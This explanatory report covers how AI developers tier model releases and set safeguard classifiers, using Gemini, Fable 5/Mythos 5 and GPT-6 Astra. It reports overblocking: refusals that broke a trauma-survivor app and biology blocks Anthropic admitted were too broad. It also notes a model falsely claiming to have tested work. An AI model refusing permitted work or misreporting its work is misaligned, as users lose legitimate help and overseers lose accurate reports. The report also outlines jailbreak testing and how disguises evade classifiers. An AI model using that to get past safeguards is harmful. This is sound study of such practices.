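The change Google did announce made the filters less strict overall in the more finished version. On 7 May it moved image generation from experimental to preview, and Kampf (2025), in *Create and edit images with Gemini 2.0 in preview*, listed "significantly reduced filter block rates" among the improvements. She did not mention watermarks. Google may have blocked watermark removal while relaxing other filters, but the announcement gives no figures or categories.

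### Trauma apps and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview

On 6 May 2025, the day before that announcement, Google released an updated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some developers had the opposite problem. Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, was building a platform that turns sexual violence survivors' accounts into structured reports for legal use. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, citing his interview with The Register, reports that the new version blocked this material even though he had set the filters to allow it. Darcy said that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used his apps, and that some users got stuck during intake interviews. An app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder also stopped working.

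Darcy asked Google to restore settings based on users' consent, but the filters may not have caused the refusals. When a Google Cloud filter blocks an answer, it deletes the text and returns the reason code "SAFETY" if the filter is adjustable or "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" if it is fixed. A forum post apparently about the same platform, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, describes replies like "I can't help with that" and empty boilerplate. Those sound like trained refusals, which no filter setting could have turned off.

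Some users blamed a fixed filter. Pierrot_Sala complained in *Safety Settings Error* that the adjustable filters had seemed to malfunction since the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. The user added that a fixed filter had begun overriding users' settings in the few days before the post, blocking some discussions of trauma and sometimes reacting to ordinary words like "girl". A Google representative passed the complaint to the engineering team. Both problems may have existed at once. Google confirmed to reporters that it knew of Darcy's report but did not explain the change.

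Google made the disruption worse by redirecting a dated model name. According to the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, developers who had chosen the March preview, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25", began receiving the May version without notice. Choosing a fixed version was supposed to protect them from such changes. The thread's title was later updated to say that Google had formally responded after eight days.

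In reply to the complaint about the trauma app, one forum user said the May model was meant only for feedback and testing. That is a fair warning to anyone relying on an unfinished model to help survivors make police reports. But the post's author also described several meetings with Google staff and a contract under negotiation worth five figures a month, so Google apparently knew about the intended use. The preview label gave Google reason to withdraw the March model, but it doesn't justify sending requests for that model to a different one without telling anyone.

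Google released another preview in June and the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June. Techzine reported no fix for Darcy's apps. Google later promised two weeks' notice before it withdraws a preview, which addresses the lack of warning but not the refusals.

### Whether an experimental model needs a safety report

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model, its limits and its safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) called this an apparent violation of promises that Google had made to the US government and at international AI safety summits.

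Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the model an "experimental" release. A spokesperson later told Fortune that the model had been tested before release. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, records both replies. It also reports that Google did not answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken part in the testing.

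Google published the card on 16 April, when it made a preview version available. PauseAI considers that preview essentially the same model as the experimental one. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that one AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

Developers have some reason to delay a detailed report on an experimental model. The model may last only a few weeks, and the report could be out of date before outsiders finish reading it. Early users may also find problems that belong in the report.

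But a safety report is most useful when people first get access to a model, and anyone could use this one from the first day. Google also had test results by then, if the spokesperson was right, so it could have published a short provisional card and revised it later. The label is a poor trigger for publication because the developer can change it at will. When Google relabelled the 2.5 models in the Gemini app from "experimental" to "preview", it told 9to5Google that these were just name changes. How many people can use a model and what it can do are better guides to when a report is due.

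### Test releases under EU and California law

In March 2025 this dispute was about voluntary promises. The EU AI Act's main duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026.

The EU duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. The Act defines this as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Research, testing and development before that point are exempt. The Act has no general exemption for a model already on the market under an experimental label, so a free preview open to the European public would normally count. A private test with a few invited companies is harder to classify, particularly if they pay for it.

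The Act requires developers to provide documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require a public model card of the kind Google's critics wanted.

California's law comes closer to settling the model-card dispute. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, which the law defines by the very large amount of computing used to train it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. But giving third parties access primarily to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.

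Hiring a security firm to attack an unreleased model fits that exception well, but an open experimental release does not, since most people who use a free chatbot want help with their own work. A developer could still argue that it opened the model mainly to gather feedback, though that argument is weaker for previews that Google now allows in production. The California duty also applies to substantially modified versions of existing models, so a developer that changes a model heavily between its preview and stable versions may owe a second report.

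### What to fix, record and retest on promotion

Before promoting a version to stable, the developer should review the problems found in testing and decide which behaviours to block, allow or leave to customers' settings. It should then freeze the weights, filters, default thresholds and any system prompt together under one dated name. If it later retires that version, requests to the old name should return an error, as they typically do for retired models on Google Cloud. Customers then know immediately that something has changed, whereas the silent redirect in May 2025 left applications running on a model their makers had not tested.

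The record for each version should list those components, who had access, and how often the version blocked harmful and harmless requests. Customers also need a short public account of what changed, organized by subject. If they read only "significantly reduced filter block rates", they learn that the filters block less, but not whether the change affects their own work.

Retesting means sending the same requests to the old and new versions and comparing the answers one by one, because averages can hide a serious failure. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 harmless requests, of which 10 come from apps for trauma survivors. The old version wrongly blocks 50, none of them from those apps. The new version wrongly blocks only 30, which lowers the overall error rate from 5% to 3%, but these include all 10 requests from the trauma apps, so those apps stop working.

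The developer should repeat the comparison for every product and kind of output, and confirm that each filter runs. In *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image*, Yash0314 reported that the adjustable filters seemed to have no effect on an image model, and considered screening each request with a second model, which would double the cost.

Customers can protect themselves with a smaller version of the same test. They should choose a dated version, set its thresholds explicitly and save the reason codes for blocked requests. They should also keep a set of their own difficult requests ready to run, because Google's notice period for a preview may leave them only two weeks to find a replacement.

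## Deciding which capabilities to withhold from each tier

A developer that offers a model in both a public tier and a more permissive one has to decide which requests the model will refuse in the public tier. Anthropic and OpenAI explain these decisions case by case, but their explanations in 2026 follow roughly the same order.

The developer first tests the model with its safeguards off, so that the results show what the model can do rather than how well the safeguards work. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 this way, and the results also show the capabilities that approved partners get. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with the access it gives vetted defenders instead of the public settings.

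The developer then compares the results with what the public can already use, including its older models, rivals' products and models whose weights anyone can download. Withholding a capability does little good if attackers can get it elsewhere.

Next, the developer estimates harm and benefit. The harm depends on how many people could misuse the skill, how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The developer weighs that against how many legitimate users would lose the skill and how well a weaker model would serve them. Zvi argues that a public user's realistic alternative to Fable 5 was using Opus 4.8 all the time, not Mythos 5, so an occasional block is a minor drawback. That is true for a programmer who rarely sees a block, but a biologist whose requests mostly go to Opus anyway gains little from Fable 5.

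A developer can release a skill to everyone, block it in the public tier, give the whole model only to partners, or release nothing. Even the last option leaves some risk, because the weights still exist. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unguarded biology skills, for example by stealing the weights, which a block on the public tier would not prevent.

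### The formal thresholds

Both companies have written policies that define dangerous levels of capability in advance.

| Policy | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of that kind |
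| Anthropic, cyber | Tier 1: the model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known methods, but large operations still need human input | Tier 2: the model runs whole operations by itself, invents new offensive methods and adapts to keep its foothold |
| OpenAI, cyber | High: the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Critical: without human help, the model builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone |

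The definition of High comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the definition of Critical from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

These levels determine when a developer must add safeguards, but not which capabilities it should withhold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, and it placed the model in Tier 1 for cyber. It still blocked both fields in Fable 5. It said the cyber test results were strong enough to justify extra blocks despite the lower tier. In biology, it said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

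Two models on the same side of a threshold can also get different blocks. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a later general-purpose model, Anthropic again found CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It applied only the protections it had used for Opus 4.8, because it judged that Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5's chemical and biological risk. That comparison doesn't explain the lighter protections by itself, since a model could equal Mythos 5's risk without exceeding it. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, but kept the stricter biology safeguards on its public counterpart.

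OpenAI's levels are no more specific about what to withhold. The company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical but released it to the public after adding safeguards it considered sufficient. Anthropic gave its own model a lower rating and also released it to the public. Both companies withheld advanced offensive cyber work and offered the rest, although a customer comparing "Tier 1" with "Critical" would expect two very different public products.

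Threshold definitions can change. According to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic's April wording for Mythos Preview defined CB-2 as the ability to significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, produce weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By June, a model had to be able to replace rare experts to meet the definition, which is harder than helping them, but the weapon no longer had to be worse than past catastrophes. Anthropic said in June that an unguarded Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding would have met the April requirement for significant help, though perhaps not the one about damage. Anyone relying on a statement that a model is "below the threshold" should check which version of the threshold it refers to.

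### Why Anthropic drew the cyber line at exploitation

Anthropic published enough cybersecurity results for readers to follow the comparison step by step. The table shows results for Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's strongest public model before Fable 5.

| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw from a description of it | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
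| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | Find a flaw without hints and crash the program | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz, write access or better | Use such a flaw to write to the program's memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Progress from a crash to running its own code (average score out of 16) | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147 | Build a full working exploit from known crashes | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

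Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grows as the task gets closer to a usable attack. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, Mythos 5 succeeded only about 7% more often. It crashed 30% more OSS-Fuzz targets and gained write access to 78% more. Its ExploitBench score was nearly double Opus 4.8's, and it built ten times as many working Firefox exploits.

The failures follow the same pattern. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained control of the processor's registers, which hold data that helps determine what a program does next, but it rarely turned that into a full exploit. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 took over the running program on 13 targets and Opus 4.8 on none.

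This is why exploitation separates the tiers better than reproducing known flaws does. A maintainer can often fix a bug once she knows how to trigger it, so the skill CyberGym measures helps defenders, and Opus 4.8 already had nearly as much of it. Blocking it would have hampered defenders a lot without doing much to stop attackers. An attacker also has to turn the bug into an exploit that runs code of his choosing, which has traditionally required rare skill. Fewer defenders need exploits, and a developer can serve those who do through a restricted tier.

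The tenfold gap on Firefox may overstate Mythos 5's practical advantage, because an attacker can run a weaker model many times. If each attempt with Opus 4.8 had an independent 8.8% chance of success, 24 attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one exploit, about the same as a single attempt with Mythos 5. Part of the uplift would then be a saving in time and money. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a model that can't manage some step will tend to fail at it every time. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which limits what a hijacked page can reach, so a real attack on Firefox would be harder for both models.

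The ExploitBench scores come from runs in which the test software prompted a model to continue if it stopped early. The prompting made little difference to Mythos 5, which averaged 10.44 without it. The public version of Opus 4.8 has its cyber blocks on, so the gap between Mythos 5 and what the public could get was probably wider than the gap in scores.

Other companies' models did not close the gap. GPT-5.5 scored 4.44 on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests. The UK AI Security Institute independently tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found that they outperformed GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model the institute had tested, and performed about as well as Mythos Preview.

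The institute's tests on three simulated networks also help explain the Tier 1 rating. Mythos 5 completed an attack on an ordinary business network in 6 of 10 attempts. It did not complete one on a similar network with basic defences, though it often reached step 21 of 23, and no other model had completed that attack either. It also failed on a simulated industrial control system that Mythos Preview had successfully attacked in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly secured business networks once it was inside. No security team was defending the simulated networks, so the results don't show that the model could succeed against one.

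Anthropic blocks more than exploit writing in the public release. In its launch post, Anthropic says that Mythos-class models can also carry out the other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving from one machine to the next, so the classifiers cover offensive work in general. This makes sense if the worry is a model that runs a whole attack, because blocking one stage would leave the attacker with help on the others. But it also blocks more legitimate work. Five months after the launch post, Help Net Security still listed penetration testing, in which companies commission authorised attacks on their own systems, among the tasks that Fable 5.2 blocks.

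### Why Anthropic blocked almost all of biology

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including ordinary research. The company said it did this because it was worried about well-resourced groups using its models for highly risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

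The strongest evidence came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the teams had a plant disease specialist, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would each have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

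If generalists using Mythos 5 can match specialists at protecting a crop, they may also be able to match them at more harmful work. That inference is reasonable, but only six teams took part, and Anthropic describes no comparison group that did the exercise without the model. The generalists might have matched the specialists even without it. The graders also had to estimate the time saved, because nobody did the same work without the model.

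Anthropic's launch post gives a different example, using adeno-associated viruses, which are harmless viruses that researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. By reasoning alone, Mythos-class models outperformed a specialised protein model at predicting whether altered versions of the virus's outer shell would still assemble. Anthropic warns that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

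This example is weaker evidence of a gap between tiers than the launch post implies. According to the system card, every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the same specialised model, so the public already had much of this ability. When the researchers supplied training data that could mislead the models, the other Claude models got worse, but Mythos 5 stayed about as accurate as before. Anthropic interprets this as better scientific judgement.

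The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is also smaller in biology than in exploit writing. On a test of practical virology questions, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, both far above the expert average of 0.221. On a test of designing DNA that gets past gene synthesis companies' screening, Mythos 5 succeeded for only 2 of 10 viruses and did not reach even the lower of Anthropic's levels of concern.

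Other results counted against a CB-2 rating. In one trial, five teams of three planned catastrophic biological scenarios with help from Mythos 5, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. They also found that the model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones. It overcomplicated its designs, its initial assessments were too optimistic, and it sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test any of the designs in a laboratory.

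The case for the broad block therefore depends more on how bad the worst outcome would be than on a measured lead over Opus 4.8. Nobody can recall a released pathogen the way a software company can patch a flaw after an attack. Dangerous biology is also hard to separate from ordinary biology one request at a time. A vaccine or gene therapy laboratory also takes most of the steps in a long weapons project, so a narrow filter on weapons topics would miss most of them.

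Judging by Anthropic's own claims, the block withheld a lot of useful help from researchers. The company says that Mythos 5 made parts of its protein designers' work about ten times faster, and that 9 of 14 protein targets in one study produced strong drug candidates. Researchers on the public tier got Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic admitted that the block was too broad and said it had put a quick, safe release ahead of precision. It offered selected researchers a separate programme, but that would have done little for a graduate student with a harmless question.

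### Blocks aimed at rival developers

Fable 5 also restricts two activities that could help Anthropic's competitors. One is distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this in authoritarian countries. A model trained this way could have much of Claude's ability without any of its safeguards, which would defeat the purpose of dividing users into tiers.

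Distillation is unusual because each request can be harmless. Even the answers to a thousand algebra questions may be valuable training material, so the developer has to look for patterns across many requests. By November, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic was also stopping API users from editing Claude's earlier turns in a conversation, a trick that distillers used to extract its reasoning. Anthropic estimated that the methods in Fable 5.2 had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%, but this is hard to measure because distillers try to conceal their activity.

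The other restriction covers frontier model development, which includes building systems that feed data to a model during training, spreading the training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic says it is concerned that Claude could speed up other developers who are building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, but admits it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

No capability threshold required this block. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 met neither condition. In a review of 886 everyday uses within the company, the model sometimes stated guesses as facts or claimed to have tested work when it had not.

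With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic instead limited how much the models improved during training in areas that could accelerate AI development, such as designing better language models and speeding up the code that runs on AI chips. Help Net Security reports that both models ended up roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those areas, and that related skills such as general programming were unaffected.

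When developers limit a capability during training, there is no classifier to bypass, and the limit applies to vetted partners as well as the public. Developers also can't lift it for someone with a good reason, such as an academic who studies how training works. Anthropic in effect limited the new model's abilities in these areas to those of its existing public model, so rivals gain little there from the new one.

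The safety argument for these blocks would be more convincing if a careful rival could earn an exemption. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, even if the competitor has good safeguards, and its two verification programmes cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, not AI development. Zvi thinks Anthropic can legitimately stop others from using its models for frontier development. A company may protect its business, but it should then describe the block as partly commercial, so that customers don't assume the only reason for it is danger.

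### Mythos Preview, Astra and Argon

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made three different choices about a new model with strong cyber skills.

| Model | First users | What the public could not get | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners, April | The whole model | Replaced by later Mythos models for approved users, with guarded Fable versions for the public |
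| GPT-6 Astra | The public, September | Advanced cyber work | Public, with a separate GPT-6 Cyber for selected security customers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted partners, 30 September | The whole model | Open since 13 October to paying developers, businesses and subscribers |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). ITPro reported that they included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because the model had suddenly improved at finding and exploiting flaws without human help. The company said it hoped to offer similar abilities to all users once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse, and it offered them two months later with Fable 5.

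This choice, like OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, withheld harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Withholding both makes sense while the developer cannot reliably block only the dangerous uses. Partners can also use the delay to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools.

OpenAI had stronger evidence of danger when it released Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the benchmark's flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities during it. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and, separately, went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

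The Critical definition requires exploits for "many" well-defended systems. OpenAI describes only a few, but it interpreted the definition cautiously. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported the release on 4 September, about a month after the pause.

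OpenAI withheld only the most advanced cyber capabilities. Vetted defenders in Daybreak Blue were to get them after the first testers. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security. Accounts it considers high-risk face broader refusals, so two members of the public can get different answers from the same tier.

Astra was still refusing some cyber requests in November. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI said in announcing GPT-6 Cyber that the new model did better on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical. International Business Times Australia reported that OpenAI released it first to selected Daybreak Red customers and would extend it to all approved customers in that tier within weeks.

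Google's restriction was the shortest. The company announced Argon on 30 September for members of its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations and limits access to approved teams. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that members may not resell or share their access, and that Google had set no date for a public release. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers.

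Google's page title describes the model as now available "for everyone", but free users still have to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The remaining barrier is a subscription fee, which may discourage casual misuse but doesn't establish what the customer is allowed to test.

It isn't clear whether the public version of Argon refuses requests that it fulfills for Fairwind members. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* says Fairwind is for governments and partners that need Google's models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, which suggests that some difference remains. If there is none, Google ran a two-week staged release, which gave its partners very little time to fix anything Argon found. For Astra and Fable 5, by contrast, the restriction on cyber work continued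 after general release.

### Whether withholding serves the developer

Critics suspect that developers withhold models partly to advertise them, because calling a model "too dangerous to release" also implies that it is good. Developers run most of the tests, choose which results to publish and sell the models being tested. Google's two weeks of exclusivity could serve either an advertising campaign or a safety check.

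The UK AI Security Institute's findings are partial evidence against the suspicion that withholding capabilities is just marketing. The institute confirmed that Mythos 5 was ahead of the best fully public model it had tested, and it reported failures that a pure marketing exercise would probably have left out. However, Anthropic published these findings in its own system card. Withholding also costs Anthropic money, since researchers who can't use Fable 5 for biology have less reason to pay for it. Anthropic charges the same standard price for its public and restricted versions, so it isn't selling the missing capabilities as a premium feature.

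The complaint about market power is harder to answer. Large technology companies that get a powerful security model first are better protected, and may build better products, while smaller competitors wait. According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch found security researchers who said that even the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use downloadable models with the guardrails removed. The researchers' complaint is strongest for tasks those models already do well, because blocking those tasks doesn't hinder attackers.

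Developers can reply that flaws found by a few partners get fixed for everyone. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity, and anyone who uses Firefox benefits from the repairs. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme that includes subsidised access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. These measures spread the security benefits, but they do less for a small security firm competing with a larger one that already has the model.

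Outsiders can't know a company's motives, but they can ask it to show, for each capability it blocks, how far the model exceeds what the public already has, what harm that difference could cause and what would lead the company to lift the restriction. Anthropic's exploit results are strong evidence on the first point. Its biology evidence on that point is weaker, though the possible harm is greater. For frontier model development, Anthropic has cited a concern about rivals and admitted that it doesn't know how serious the risk is, so suspicion of self-interest is most justified there.

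## Setting and testing the blocks on the public tier

After deciding which skills to withhold from the public, a developer has to decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. Blocking on weaker evidence catches more misuse but also produces more false positives, meaning harmless requests that get blocked. A better classifier can reduce both missed misuse and false positives, but the developer has to make this tradeoff with the classifier it has at launch.

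Anthropic chose a strict setting for Fable 5 so that the model could launch sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

### The safety margin

Anthropic calls its deliberate overblocking a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cyber classifiers block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and expected the blocks to frustrate users.

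The margin catches attackers whose requests look only slightly suspicious, and it also makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 (safe) to 100 (dangerous) and blocks everything above 60. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any score by 20 points, so a request that would otherwise score 75 gets through with a 55. If the developer lowers the limit to 30, that request is blocked, and the disguise works only on requests that would otherwise score 50 or less, which are much less useful in an attack.

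Anthropic thinks the jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including one from Amazon researchers, were of this minor kind. It had just spent two weeks trying to get export controls on the model lifted, so it had a strong incentive to see them that way.

After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published the four categories its cyber classifiers are trained to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
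|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
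| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

The engineer's request for an exploit for her own test machine falls into the high-risk category, although Anthropic accepts that it may be ordinary professional work.

The rule for finding flaws is especially hard to apply. Anthropic wanted to let Fable 5 find only the vulnerabilities that other public models could find. But when a user asks the model to check some code, nobody yet knows which flaws the code contains or how hard they are to spot. A classifier therefore has to estimate this, and with a wide margin it will usually block the request.

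The margin can also make the boundary unpredictable. ALICE, a firm that tested a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, found that they blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently. A defender who gets an answer from Fable 5 can't assume that it will answer a similar question later.

### What "under 5% of sessions" means

At launch, Anthropic gave a fallback rate of under 5% of sessions on average. This is a useful measure of how often users notice the blocks, but it is easy to misinterpret.

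It counts sessions, and a session can contain one question or hundreds of steps. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, independently of the others. It would interrupt about 5% of 50-message sessions and 39% of 500-message sessions. The error rate is invented, but the example shows how a classifier that rarely errs on a single message can still disrupt a long programming job.

The figure also includes both correct and mistaken blocks. A fallback rate of 5% could mean that 5% of users are attackers, that nearly all the blocked users are harmless, or anything in between. The rate doesn't show how many attackers got through, because their sessions involve no fallback.

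The classifier often blocked harmless questions in some subjects. In a small self-published test, seconds0 gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of academic exam questions, with 15 from each subject. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology, which is much closer to what Anthropic was worried about. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The 36% depends on the mix of subjects, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks requests in ordinary use, but chance is unlikely to explain the biology result.

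Anthropic's later figures support this. On 7 August it announced a retrained biology classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, although Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model. If those tests resemble real use, roughly 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch came from requests that Anthropic was willing to let through two months later.

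Fable 5's 0.01% refusal rate on harmless requests, measured without a system prompt, can wrongly give the opposite impression, because the test covers general policy areas such as violence and child safety and counts only refusals. If Opus answers a blocked request, the user loses access to the stronger model for that request, but the test presumably doesn't count this as a refusal.

### Why most blocked sessions are harmless

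The balance between the two errors depends on how rare attackers are. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish that number, so the following example uses invented ones. Of 1,000,000 sessions, 100 are malicious and 999,900 are harmless. The developer can choose between two settings:

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious sessions caught | 99% | 95% |
| Share of harmless sessions wrongly flagged | 4% | 1% |
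| Malicious sessions stopped | 99 | 95 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 39,996 | 9,999 |
| Harmless sessions blocked per malicious one stopped | 404 | 105 |

The strict classifier catches 99% of attackers and flags only 4% of innocent users, but it still blocks about 404 innocent users for every attacker because innocent users far outnumber attackers. It flags 40,095 sessions in total, or 4.01%, which would fit under a reported fallback rate of 5%.

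The strict setting stops four more malicious sessions than the lenient one but blocks 29,997 more harmless ones, or about 7,500 for each extra malicious session stopped. It is worth using only if missing a malicious session does at least 7,500 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

In biology, where the worst case is a large number of deaths, many people would accept that tradeoff. In cybersecurity, it's less clear that the tradeoff is worth it, because most malicious sessions would not lead to a serious attack and some attackers could get the same help from another model.

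Fallback makes each mistaken block less harmful. A student who asks about cell division and gets the answer from Opus loses almost nothing. The engineer loses more, because Opus may refuse her too. Overblocking therefore mostly harms a small group of people, especially those who most need the blocked skill.

### How vetting relieves the pressure

A vetted tier lets the developer exempt that group from the block. Suppose that 20,000 of the harmless sessions in the example come from security professionals, and that the strict classifier flags 15,000 of them because their work looks like an attack. If the developer verifies these people and gives them a tier without the block, it blocks 24,996 harmless sessions instead of 39,996. The public classifier is unchanged and still stops 99 of the 100 malicious sessions, provided that no attacker gets through the vetting.

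Most of the remaining false positives then affect people who can manage with the fallback model, so the developer is under less pressure to loosen the public blocks. Without a vetted tier, the developer would have to use one setting for attackers, students and professional defenders, whose requests can look the same. But students, hobbyists and independent researchers who can't get verified still face the strict setting, and an attacker who passes verification faces no classifier at all.

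OpenAI uses the same idea in reverse when it makes Astra stricter for high-risk accounts. To see why this helps, suppose 10,000 of the million sessions come from these accounts, including 50 of the 100 malicious sessions. If the developer uses the strict setting for those 10,000 sessions and the lenient setting for the rest, it stops 97 malicious sessions and blocks about 10,300 harmless ones.

Compared with using the lenient setting for everyone, this stops two more malicious sessions and adds about 300 wrongful blocks. That is 150 wrongful blocks for each additional malicious session stopped, instead of 7,500. The gain depends on how well the developer can identify risky accounts. Users wrongly classed as risky get worse service and may not know why.

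### How Fable 5's cyber safeguards held up

The example treats every malicious session as a separate attacker, but a real attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. So the developer needs more than a high catch rate on ordinary malicious requests. It also has to find out how much work it takes to deliberately break the safeguards. It can't fully learn this from live traffic, because it may never notice the attacks its classifiers miss.

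Anthropic wrote offensive cyber tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, building ransomware or compromising a target system. It chose tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so that a failure would show that the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the skill. It then used its own systems and asked several outside groups to try to complete the tasks despite the safeguards. The tests distinguish universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock a single task.

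| Attacker | What they attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow successes, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
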